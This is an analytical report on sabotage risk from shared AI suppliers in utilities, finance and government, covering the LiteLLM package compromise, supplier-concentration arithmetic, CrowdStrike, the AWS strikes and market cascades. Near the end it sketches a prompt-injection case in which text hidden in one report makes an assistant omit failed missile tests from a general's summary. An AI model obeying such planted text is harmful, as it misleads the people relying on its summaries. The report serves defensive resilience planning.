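| Training data | Web pages and public datasets | Models that developers train on it later, often after months and with uncertain effect |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces, which make up the model | Everyone who downloads a tampered file, or every user at once if the developer runs the model for them |
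| Software packages | Ready-made code that connects models to other programs | Everyone who installs the new version, starting within minutes |
| Cloud services | Rented computers and storage | Every customer who depends on the affected site, at once |
| Chips | The processors that train and run models | Mainly buyers of new chips, over months, because installed ones usually keep working |
| Updates | The supplier's route into customers' systems | Everyone who accepts updates automatically, often within hours |

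The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) ranks specialised chips as the most concentrated link in the AI supply chain, but trouble spreads faster through software. If a saboteur stopped chip production, almost everyone planning to expand would be hurt but would have time to adapt, whereas a compromised software package can reach thousands of organisations within hours.

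Customers may also depend on the same supplier without knowing it. Ten utilities could buy assistants from ten different firms that all built their products on the same model. The Financial Stability Board adds that large technology companies increasingly offer chips, cloud services and models together, so a customer could lose several of these at once.

Exposure also depends on how the supplier delivers the model. A closed model usually runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and anyone who can alter it there alters it for every customer. An organisation can store an open-weight model on its own machines, where a later break-in at the supplier cannot change it. The organisation still has to check that the file was sound when it arrived, because intruders can get into sites that distribute models, as the July breach of Hugging Face showed.

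### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program send requests to language models from many providers. Programmers and their automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public registry for Python code. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions to PyPI.

In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers say they believe the attack began further up the supply chain, with Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically on LiteLLM's code. Someone had already compromised the scanner. The attackers apparently used stolen credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process.

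The malware collected passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services and databases, and sent them to the attackers. Attackers can use stolen keys to tamper with another package and then steal its users' keys as well. Datadog, a security company, traced the same campaign through Trivy, the JavaScript registry npm and the security firm Checkmarx before it reached LiteLLM. Three days later, the campaign reached Telnyx, a package for telephone services.

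PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the tampered LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry quarantined them. LiteLLM says the versions were available for only about 40 minutes, and InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports just over 40,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably the best because it runs the registry. But the number of organisations affected must be well below 119,000, since automated systems often install the same package many times a day.

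At its usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, LiteLLM would have been installed roughly 260,000 times in that period, so the tampered versions made up nearly half of all installs. The users who installed them had let their systems fetch the newest version. Most of the others had presumably "pinned" the package, meaning they had told their systems to install one particular version. Some victims had never chosen LiteLLM, because another package, such as a toolkit for building AI agents, had installed it for them. An inventory that lists only products would miss this indirect dependency.

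As far as anyone knows, the LiteLLM attackers were thieves, but saboteurs could have used the same stolen keys. The theft might have gone on much longer if the attackers had been more careful. According to Trend Micro, another security company, people noticed the malware because a bug in it overloaded and crashed a machine.

PyPI, the registry for Python packages, suggests that programmers wait a few days, for example three, before installing any new version. This would have protected them from both the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks, which PyPI contained within four hours. Waiting helps only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime, and it can delay urgent security fixes unless programmers make an exception for them. It would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because the intruders went unnoticed for months.

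### Ten firms and one supplier

Suppose ten firms each face a 2 percent yearly chance of a major outage caused by their AI supplier. If they use separate suppliers that fail independently, the chance that five or more firms have an outage in the same year is about 7 in 10 million. The chance that five particular firms have an outage and the other five do not is 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁵, or about 3 in a billion, and there are 252 ways to choose five firms from ten. Including the chance of six or more outages barely changes the result.

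Now suppose all ten firms use one supplier, whose failure stops all of them. The chance that five or more fail in the same year is then 2 in 100, about 27,000 times higher. The expected number of failures is still 0.2 a year, because all ten firms failing together once in 50 years produces the same average as each firm failing separately once in 50 years.

| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Chance that five or more fail | Chance that all ten fail |
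|---|---|---|---|
| Ten suppliers, each with a 2% chance of failing | 0.2 | 7 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| One supplier with a 2% chance | 0.2 | 2% | 2% |
| One supplier with a 0.5% chance | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Two suppliers, each with a 2% chance and five customers | 0.2 | 4% | 0.04% |

None of the ten firms has much reason to worry about sharing a supplier. A manager at Tarn Valley Water sees a 2 percent chance of an outage whether or not the other firms use the same product, and she may even prefer the popular one because nobody will blame her for choosing it. The extra risk falls on the public, who could cope with an outage at one water company but perhaps not at all ten at once.

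Simultaneous failures are also harder to repair. Suppose a company that fails alone borrows engineers from its neighbours and recovers in one day, but ten that fail together have nobody to borrow from and need five days each. If each supplier has a 2% chance of failing in a year, the expected annual loss is about 0.2 company-days with separate suppliers and 1 company-day (0.02 × 10 × 5) with a shared one.

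The figure for separate suppliers is too optimistic because real suppliers are rarely fully independent. If all ten suppliers rented computers from one cloud company, and that company had a 0.1 percent chance each year of failing badly enough to stop them all, a mass failure would be more than a thousand times more likely than the table suggests. A regulator that considers the sector diverse because it has ten brands could therefore be badly wrong.

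### Are large suppliers better defended?

A large supplier can employ hundreds of security specialists, while a small water company may have none. If sharing such a supplier cuts the yearly chance of an outage from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the expected number of outages falls by three quarters, which for most firms would be a good reason to share.

A mass failure would still be nearly 7,000 times more likely than with ten independent suppliers. If simultaneous outages last five times as long, the expected loss is 0.005 × 10 × 5, or 0.25 company-days a year, slightly more than with the ten worse suppliers. So whether sharing a supplier is better overall depends on how much harder it is to recover from a joint failure, which few organisations have tried to measure.

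It is also hard to know whether a supplier's yearly chance of a major failure is as low as 0.5 percent. A supplier with that level of risk has about a 98 percent chance of going five years without a major failure, compared with about 90 percent for a supplier whose yearly risk is 2 percent. Five years without a major failure is therefore only weak evidence that a supplier has the lower risk, and many AI suppliers have not been in business much longer than that.

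Unlike storms, saboteurs choose their targets. The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) described a "monoculture penalty", in which common products suffer more attacks partly because they are more attractive to attackers. In the example, these extra attacks would have to quadruple the supplier's chance of failure to cancel the whole reduction in expected failures. Ordinary criminals seem unlikely to cause such an increase, because they already attack everyone. It is more plausible that a state would cause it if it wanted to disrupt a whole sector and would otherwise have to break into ten companies separately.

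### The software-monoculture debate

Security experts had much the same argument about Microsoft Windows more than twenty years ago. In farming, a monoculture is a crop of genetically similar plants that one disease can wipe out. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues applied the idea to computers in *CyberInsecurity* (2003), arguing that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Daniel Geer then lost his job as chief technology officer of a consulting company (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006).

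In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a published exchange with a critic, Geer distinguished two national risks. One is an attack on something unique and essential, such as the system American banks use to send one another large payments. Its owner can reduce this risk by spending money on defences and spare copies. The other is a cascade, in which each infected computer attacks more computers. Cascades spread most easily when all the machines are alike, and Geer thought only a greater variety of systems could prevent them.

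Dave Aucsmith replied that variety is expensive. Every extra system needs its own software and trained staff, and airlines prefer to fly few types of aircraft even though a design fault could ground the whole fleet. Bradner (2004) called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". With ten unrelated operating systems, a flaw in one would endanger only about 10 percent of an organisation's machines, but he doubted that anyone could find more than three.

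Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later had doubts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still thought monocultures were dangerous but argued that computers running the same software differ in their settings, networks and protective programs. The Storm worm, for example, infected between 1 and 10 million of the more than a billion computers it might have reached. He also thought that two suppliers were little better than one, and that a network with more kinds of software gives attackers more ways in.

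The table partly supports him. Splitting the ten firms between two suppliers roughly doubles the chance that at least five fail, because either supplier's failure is enough. But it cuts the chance that all ten fail from 2 percent to 0.04 percent. A country should therefore prefer two suppliers only if it could manage with half its water companies out of action.

Schneier's point about differences between computers is weaker for AI, and for automatic updates in general, because customers have already agreed to install what their supplier sends, whereas a worm has to get past each victim's defences. Storm infected at most about 1 percent of its possible victims, while nearly half of LiteLLM installs during the attack were of a tampered version. These percentages measure different things, but the gap is large enough to matter. In the ten-firm example, if the shared supplier fails in 2 percent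 of years and each customer then has a 50 percent chance of failing with it, the chance that five or more fail is still 1.2 percent a year. If each customer's chance is only 1 percent, five or more failures become less likely than with ten separate suppliers.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, proposed a compromise in which everyone runs the same software but a computer automatically varies each copy, so that an attack that works on one copy may fail on another. Microsoft had announced something similar for Windows Vista in 2006. Such variation does little against a malicious update, which runs as the supplier's own code on every copy. It also doesn't change what a language model has learned, so instructions hidden in a document would probably still work against many customers of the same model.

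Using a variety of AI systems can still be useful if an organisation keeps its setup simple. The Financial Stability Board warns that relying on too many providers makes systems complicated and hard to manage. A small utility with three language models might manage all of them badly, and would probably do better with one model and a way to operate without it.

### What CrowdStrike's accident showed

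CrowdStrike is an American company whose security software runs on the computers of many large organisations. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The update grounded flights and disrupted health care and government agencies, according to TechTarget.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread because many businesses that run critical services used CrowdStrike. A supplier's market share can therefore be a poor guide to the damage its failure would do. A supplier whose software runs on 1 percent of all computers, including those of most airlines, is more dangerous than one whose software runs on 10 percent, spread evenly among households.

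The fix was simple but slow. GeekWire describes it as starting the computer in a restricted mode and deleting one file. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff generally had to do this by hand on each machine unless their organisation found a way to automate it. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take more than 2 million hours, or about a year's work for a thousand people.

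A saboteur could have made the same failure much worse. CrowdStrike's customers knew at once that something was wrong, the company wanted to help and could identify the faulty file, and deleting that file got the computers working again. A malicious update could lie dormant until most customers had installed it and copied it into their backups, then take effect during a heatwave or a war. It could destroy data, so removing the update would not restore the service. Customers would also have reason to distrust the supplier's next update, even if it fixed the problem.

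A saboteur might harm the users of an AI system without crashing it. If a sabotaged update made the pump scheduler that Tarn Valley shares with about 40 utilities slightly worse on hot days, each utility might mistake its own problem for model drift. They would be more likely to suspect the supplier if they compared records, but competitors and small public bodies don't often do that.

The accident is weaker evidence about how likely such an attack is. CrowdStrike's staff already had access to the release system that sent out the faulty file. An attacker would have to break in, get past the supplier's checks and avoid notice until the update went out. The LiteLLM and SolarWinds attackers managed this, but neither group set out to stop its victims' services.

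### Losing the supplier

A saboteur who can't tamper with a supplier's product may still be able to stop the supplier from delivering it. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of AWS's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Chan (2026) in *Iran's revenge*. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride-sharing and food delivery among the services disrupted. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known military action to disrupt a big American technology company's data centre, according to *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* in *The Nation*, a Thai newspaper. The strikes were open acts of war, but a bank whose systems stop has the same problem whether the attack was open or covert.

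AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three zones, which are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another. If a fire or power cut stops one data centre, others can usually take over. But Mike Chapple, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, said that losing several centres in one zone could leave too little capacity for the work.

In Bahrain, damage from the Gulf strikes reached a second zone in April and took the whole region offline. AWS accepted that this was more than its design could withstand, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. If three zones each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing two or more in a year is about 3 in 10,000. But one war can damage all three, so the chance of losing them together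 may be close to the chance of a war.

On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Work on the other two UAE zones was continuing more than six months after the first Iranian strikes.

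Physical attacks affect fewer customers than bad updates, but the disruption can last much longer. Chan notes that the strikes caused local disruption, whereas earlier AWS software failures spread around the world. The CrowdStrike update hit millions of computers worldwide, but they worked again once someone deleted the faulty file.

A bank with a single computer room in the same city could also have lost everything in the strikes, while cloud customers with copies in another country could restart their work there. The strikes therefore do not prove that organisations should leave the cloud. Relying on a model in a distant data centre adds the most exposure for a utility that used to run its pumps entirely on site.

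Governments can also cut customers off without damaging anything. If sanctions barred a supplier from serving a country, every customer there might lose the same model on the same day. A supplier may also withdraw a service for its own reasons, such as cost, safety or a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In either case, engineers can't repair the outage because nothing is broken. An ordinary business decision is not sabotage, but a government that orders a cut-off to stop another country's hospitals from working would come close to it.

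After an attack, a supplier may withdraw all or part of its product as a precaution. LiteLLM paused new releases after the March compromise while it reviewed its systems, then published a clean version on 30 March. Its customers could keep using older versions in the meantime. If a developer withdrew a closed model that runs only on its own computers, customers would have no older version to use.

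An organisation can partly protect itself against all these losses by keeping an open-weight model on its own machines, where a supplier cannot withdraw it. It needs suitable hardware and someone who knows how to run the model, and a smaller model may do the job less well. If it has never tried switching to the spare model, it also has little idea how long the switch would take or which other programs would stop working.

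## Exposure in financial markets and payments

Banks and investment firms share suppliers, as utilities do, but they also affect one another through prices. When one firm sells shares, the price falls for everyone who holds them, and other firms' computers may respond by selling too. A saboteur might therefore disrupt a market by feeding false information to these computers, without breaking into any of the firms. Payments are vulnerable for a different reason. Software approves or rejects each one within a second or so, which is too fast for a bank to have a person check most of them first.

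### How much AI acts without approval

Trading firms use AI to forecast prices, read the news and split large orders into small ones that disturb the price less. Lenders use it to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Fraud models compare each payment with the customer's usual behaviour and block those that look suspicious. AI agents have begun to help with this work too. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) describes agents detecting fraud in live contact centres, though techUK is a trade body for technology companies and has an interest in promoting their products.

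The best recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86 percent used AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80 percent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions and 22 percent had agents with "conditional autonomy". Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The figures overlap because a firm can have several kinds of agent.

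Fewer than 10 percent of surveyed firms used or planned to use AI agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report.

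However, figures about agents leave out much of the automation in finance. A conventional fraud model or trading program can act on its own without being an agent, and many did so long before language models existed. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reported that 55 percent of AI uses in the previous survey, from 2024, involved some automated decision-making. That figure is out of date, and it counts uses whereas the 2026 figures count firms, so we can't tell from comparing them whether automation has grown.

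Counting every firm equally also obscures which firms matter most. Lewis Silkin notes that ten respondents accounted for 43 percent of reported AI systems and 62 percent of the most important ones. If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents is a very large bank, the 2 percent figure greatly understates the risk.

### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported Syria's government, took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American shares fell by about 1 percent within roughly two minutes, which temporarily cut the value of the companies in the S&P 500 by about $136 billion. The agency and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

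Many observers blamed programs that scan headlines for alarming words and sell automatically. The speed of the fall makes this plausible, but some programs probably reacted to the falling price without reading the tweet. Other traders may have withdrawn their offers to buy, in which case a fairly small number of sales could have moved prices a long way.

The lasting damage was small, since those who sold at the bottom lost roughly what the buyers gained. The hackers may not have been targeting the market, because the group often hijacked news organisations' accounts for publicity. But they moved the whole American stock market by breaking into one account, which did not belong to a financial firm.

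A modern language model could look for a second report before selling, but competition discourages waiting. Suppose selling at once saves a firm 1 percent when an alarming report is true and costs it 1 percent when the report is false. The firm then gains on average from selling immediately whenever the report is more likely to be true than not, and a headline from a major news agency is far more likely to be true than not. A saboteur who takes over a trusted account benefits from its record of accuracy. A trading agent that reads whole articles is also open to prompt injection, so a saboteur could plant instructions in the article as well as false news.

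### The flash crash of 2010

American shares had fallen much further on 6 May 2010, without any false report. Prices were already down because of worries about Greek debt when they plunged within minutes. The Dow Jones index was about 9 percent down on the day at its lowest point, but it regained most of the sudden loss within about half an hour.

The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint explanation that September. A fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which increased the volume and made the program sell faster.

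Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included placing fake orders on the day of the crash. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to it. He wanted to make money, so he needed the market to keep working.

The selling in 2013 stopped once people learned that the news was false, but in 2010 there was no false report to correct, because computers were reacting to each other's trades. A saboteur would do the most damage by combining the two, using a false report to start a fall on a day when selling is likely to trigger more selling.

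### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose a false report pushes prices down by 1 percent, and each 1 percent fall triggers selling that causes a further fall of *r* percent. The first fall leads to a second of *r* percent, which leads to a third of *r*² percent, and so on. As long as *r* is between 0 and 1, the total fall in percent is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

| *r* | Total fall after a 1% shock | Fall if trading stops after three steps |
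|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.75% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 2.44% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.71% |

An *r* of 0.5 therefore doubles the original shock, and an *r* of 0.8 multiplies it by five. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and prices in this simple model keep falling until something else stops them. A small increase in *r* matters much more in a fragile market. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total fall from 2 to 2.5 percent, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the fall from 5 to 10 percent.

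In a real market, *r* changes constantly and usually drops once bargain hunters start to buy. It is also hard to measure. For example, it is unclear how much of the 1 percent fall in 2013 came from the tweet itself and how much came from later selling.

Similar models can raise *r* because fewer firms are willing to buy when the others sell. In a simple example with ten equal funds, each fund that sells after a 1 percent fall lowers the price by another 0.1 percent, and each fund that buys raises it by 0.1 percent. If the funds all use different models, perhaps six sell, one buys and three wait, so *r* is 0.5 and the total fall is 2 percent. If eight funds use the same model and all sell while the other two wait, *r* is 0.8 and the total fall is 5 percent.

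A shared model could also calm the market. If it classified the report as false and all eight funds bought, *r* would be −0.8 and the total fall would be only about 0.6 percent. But a saboteur can choose a false report that the model is likely to classify as true, and this is easier when the funds share one model than when they use eight different ones.

Firms can't assume that programs will act independently just because different people built them. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which trading programs never communicated but kept responding to one another's trades. The programs could gradually arrive at behaviour that amounted to price manipulation.

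### What trading halts can do

Exchanges can break the loop by pausing trading. During the flash crash, automatic controls at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, do so again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. Single shares have their own limits and shorter pauses.

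A pause in trading gives people time to find out whether the news is true and buyers time to return. With an *r* of 0.8, stopping after three steps limits the fall to 2.44 percent. The pause helps only if *r* is lower when trading resumes, because otherwise the selling continues as before.

Trading halts can also make selling worse, since traders who expect one may hurry to sell before it starts. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. A saboteur's only aim might be to close the market by triggering a halt, though the 2013 fall was far too small to trigger a market-wide one.

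### What central bankers expect

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) gives the committee's view that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. There was little evidence that firms were using it for core decisions in credit, insurance or trading, partly because they found it too unpredictable and hard to interpret. But the committee thought the risk was likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". It also noted that firms might adopt more AI than is good for everyone, because a firm keeps the profits from its trading agent while sharper price movements harm the whole market.

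Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned of one of these dangers in a June speech. She said that trading agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In the arithmetic above, this would be a rise in *r*.

Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the FPC, was less inclined to seek new rules. In a speech published in November, he compared AI agents to human agents, whose interests have always differed somewhat from those of the people they act for. He stressed governance, transparency and compliance with existing regulations, according to Legal 500. This approach suits cases where an agent misbehaves or is hijacked, because a firm can find the fault and answer for it. It does less about agents that all follow their instructions but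 sell at the same time. The FPC noted in November that the market could be harmed even if each system worked as intended, according to Business Quarter.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, was more worried about attackers. In August, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, he wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He called the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern, according to the Board's summary of his letter (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He asked governments to support the safe release of new models. He asked financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack, and to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

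Most of what worried Bailey would also threaten a bank that used no AI, so it is not added exposure in the sense used here. Better hacking tools also force firms to fix software flaws faster, and the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that hurried changes could themselves disrupt services. CrowdStrike's faulty update shows how that can happen.

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has argued that hostile actors could use AI to search for weaknesses in markets run by AI. The authorities have to watch a very complicated system, while an attacker needs to find only one weak point. If many firms use similar models, an attacker with a good copy of one could also test which kinds of false news would make most of the firms sell.

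The argument is sound, but an attacker would struggle to get a good copy of trading firms' models, which the firms guard closely and change often. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real market without being noticed or losing money. Someone who did find a reliable way to make prices fall would be tempted to profit from it quietly, though a state at war might not care about the profit. Regulators can search for weaknesses too, and they can ask firms for information that outsiders lack. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are studying AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets, in an experiment called Project Logos.

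In November 2026, the Bank of England still considered the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions limited. But its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, gave more attention to incidents in which developers had failed to control their agents, and to groups of agents affecting one another. It described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability than before.

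### When payments stop or deposits flee

A saboteur could stop people from being paid by tampering with a bank's fraud model, even while the payment system runs normally. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day. Its fraud model blocks 0.2 percent of them, or 20,000, and staff can review 30,000 a day. If a saboteur altered the model to block 5 percent, the bank would have 500,000 blocked payments a day, including wages and rent, and staff would need almost 17 days to review one day's worth.

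The bank could fall back on fixed rules, such as blocking only large payments to new recipients. More fraud would get through, but for a few days this would probably do less harm than blocking half a million payments a day. For this to work, the bank must have kept those rules up to date and given someone on the night shift the authority to switch to them.

Business Quarter reports that the FPC thinks widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. If a false report claimed that a bank was failing, AI agents instructed to protect their owners' savings might all withdraw the money within minutes. The withdrawals could then cause the bank to fail, because it lends out much of what it holds and can't call those loans back quickly. Unlike a share price, a bank that has run out of cash may not recover when people learn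 the truth.

Some financial institutions already restrict outside AI agents' access to customer accounts. This slows a mass withdrawal and limits what a hijacked agent can do. But customers could still withdraw money themselves, and it is still unclear who must compensate a customer for an agent's mistake.

### Shared suppliers and the rules for them

British financial firms depend on a few technology companies for their AI. In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the reported AI systems but 53 percent of the most important ones. The three largest suppliers in each category accounted for 79 percent of reported supplier relationships for cloud and computing and 54 percent for access to AI models. These shares were 73 and 44 percent in 2024, but a different set of firms answered that survey, which may explain part of the rise.

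These percentages count relationships, so a small contract counts as much as a large one. They may also miss cases where several suppliers have built on the same model. According to Lewis Silkin, 77 percent of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the AI systems they had built, but only 24 percent could do so for systems they had bought. Most relied on the supplier's assurances instead. Many considered their cloud services critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

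Outside Britain, the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns of heavy reliance on a small cluster of suppliers. Sweden's financial regulator, FI, found that 48.7 percent of the serious IT incidents financial firms had reported since April 2025 involved outside suppliers, according to Realtid's *FI*. Roughly one supplier in ten had at least 50 contracts with more than 20 firms in total. The main danger, as with the ten firms that share one supplier, is that many firms fail on the same day.

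Only a small share of the Swedish incidents were malicious, and internal system faults were the most common cause. FI warned against concluding that the threat is low, because attackers can prepare inside a network for a long time without causing a reportable incident. Judging by these figures, though, a bank will use its fallback far more often for accidents than for sabotage.

Swedish firms report these incidents under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA requires financial firms to test their technology and keep a register of their technology suppliers. European regulators use the registers to identify suppliers whose failure would affect many firms. They can inspect these critical suppliers and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, order firms to stop using it.

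The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 names. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The cloud companies also sell access to AI models, so the regulators may be able to examine some of those models indirectly.

Britain's critical third parties regime also took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and the supplier must then meet resilience standards, run tests and report serious incidents. In January 2026, a committee of British MPs questioned whether the authorities were doing enough about AI in finance. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA published their replies in April, which Regulation Tomorrow covers. In July, the Bank was still stressing the importance of "operationalising" the regime, and the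 Treasury seems not to have designated any AI developer by then.

Designation would let regulators see how many banks depend on one model, which no single bank can find out, but it would not create a second supplier. Regulators would also hesitate to order every bank to leave a supplier that handles much of the sector's computing, because the order could cause the outage they fear. The Bank of England concluded from recent failures at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services that firms should not rely on a single provider of critical software, Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

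The FCA is also extending its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. Comparing reports from several banks could help the FCA recognise an attack that each bank would have mistaken for model drift on its own.

### The five questions for finance

The answers differ more between uses of AI than between banks. Those in the table are judgements about a typical large firm.

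| Question | Trading | Fraud control in payments | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much authority does the AI have? | Older programs act alone within limits, while newer AI mostly recommends | Acts alone on most payments | Scores applications and may decide simple ones alone |
| How fast do its errors take effect? | Seconds | At once if it blocks payments | Days if it refuses good borrowers, months or years if it accepts bad ones |
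| How many organisations share its supplier? | Many share news feeds and cloud services, but large firms often build their own models | Often many banks | Many lenders share a few credit agencies' data |
| Can the service run without it? | Yes, with less trading and worse prices | For a few days, with more fraud | Yes, but slowly |
| How long does recovery take? | Minutes for prices, days to settle disputed trades | Days or weeks, to review blocked payments | Months, to recheck loans |

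Most banks should examine fraud control first, because it already acts without human approval, its errors reach customers immediately, and the resulting backlog grows faster than staff can clear it. Banks can usually leave credit models until later, because a lender has time to notice that a model is rejecting too many applicants. Trading matters more to regulators than to a single firm, since even a firm with excellent controls loses money when everyone else's trading programs sell.

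AI accounts for only part of this exposure. In the 2010 flash crash, selling triggered more selling without any language models, and an insider could have sabotaged the fixed rules that banks used before they had fraud models. The FPC's evidence suggests that newer AI has so far added little to the danger in trading. That could change without a major decision by any one firm, if many firms separately let the same few models carry out actions that the models now only recommend.

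## Exposure in public administration and defence

People who depend on a state pension or need a passport can't switch to another provider, as customers of a failed bank usually can. Governments also keep records that no private company could replace, such as tax files and land titles. The extent to which AI adds to the danger of sabotage here depends largely on whether officials use it to write documents or to help make decisions about people.

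### How much AI governments use

American federal agencies, which must report their AI uses every year, listed 3,611 for 2025, about twice the 1,757 of the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). NASA accounts for a good part of the rise. FedScoop reports that its entries grew by roughly 2,260 percent to 425, which implies about 18 in 2024. Without NASA, the total still rose by about 83 percent, though some of that is probably due to better record-keeping. The Government Accountability Office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 between 2023 and 2024.

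The number of listed uses is a poor guide to exposure. A chatbot that summarises meetings and a model that screens every claim for a benefit each count as one use. Most of the listed uses were still pilots or had not started, according to FedScoop, and agencies differ widely in how many they declare "high-impact", the class that has to meet minimum safeguards. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies leave ordinary commercial products off the list unless they are high-impact. Agencies need only certify that they use such products, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt even from that.

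The best-known British figures come from a 2023 National Audit Office survey of 87 public bodies, in which 37 percent had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, and 70 percent were piloting or planning it.

The US military tracks its adoption of AI by counting users instead of separate uses. In December 2025, it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial language models, and it announced a million users within two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). On 1 September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the platform was adding ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave the latest total later that month. If the 2 million and 3 million figures are both right, about two-thirds of the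 workforce used the platform that week. It also had more than 100,000 custom AI agents by July, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, but that count does not show what the agents are allowed to do.

### From drafting to deciding

Staff seem to use GenAI.mil mostly for office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* (2026) mentions memos, slides and recommendations for awards. A saboteur would gain little by spoiling these. Reports to Congress matter more, and Pentagon officials have used the platform to write them, according to Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026).

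A saboteur can distort a briefing by making an AI assistant leave out important facts. Suppose a general asks an assistant to summarise ten reports on a new missile, and text that the saboteur inserted in one of them makes the assistant omit the two that describe failed tests. The general approves the missile based on a summary in which every sentence is true. A colleague who had read all ten reports would notice the omission, but the general asked for a summary because nobody had time to read them.

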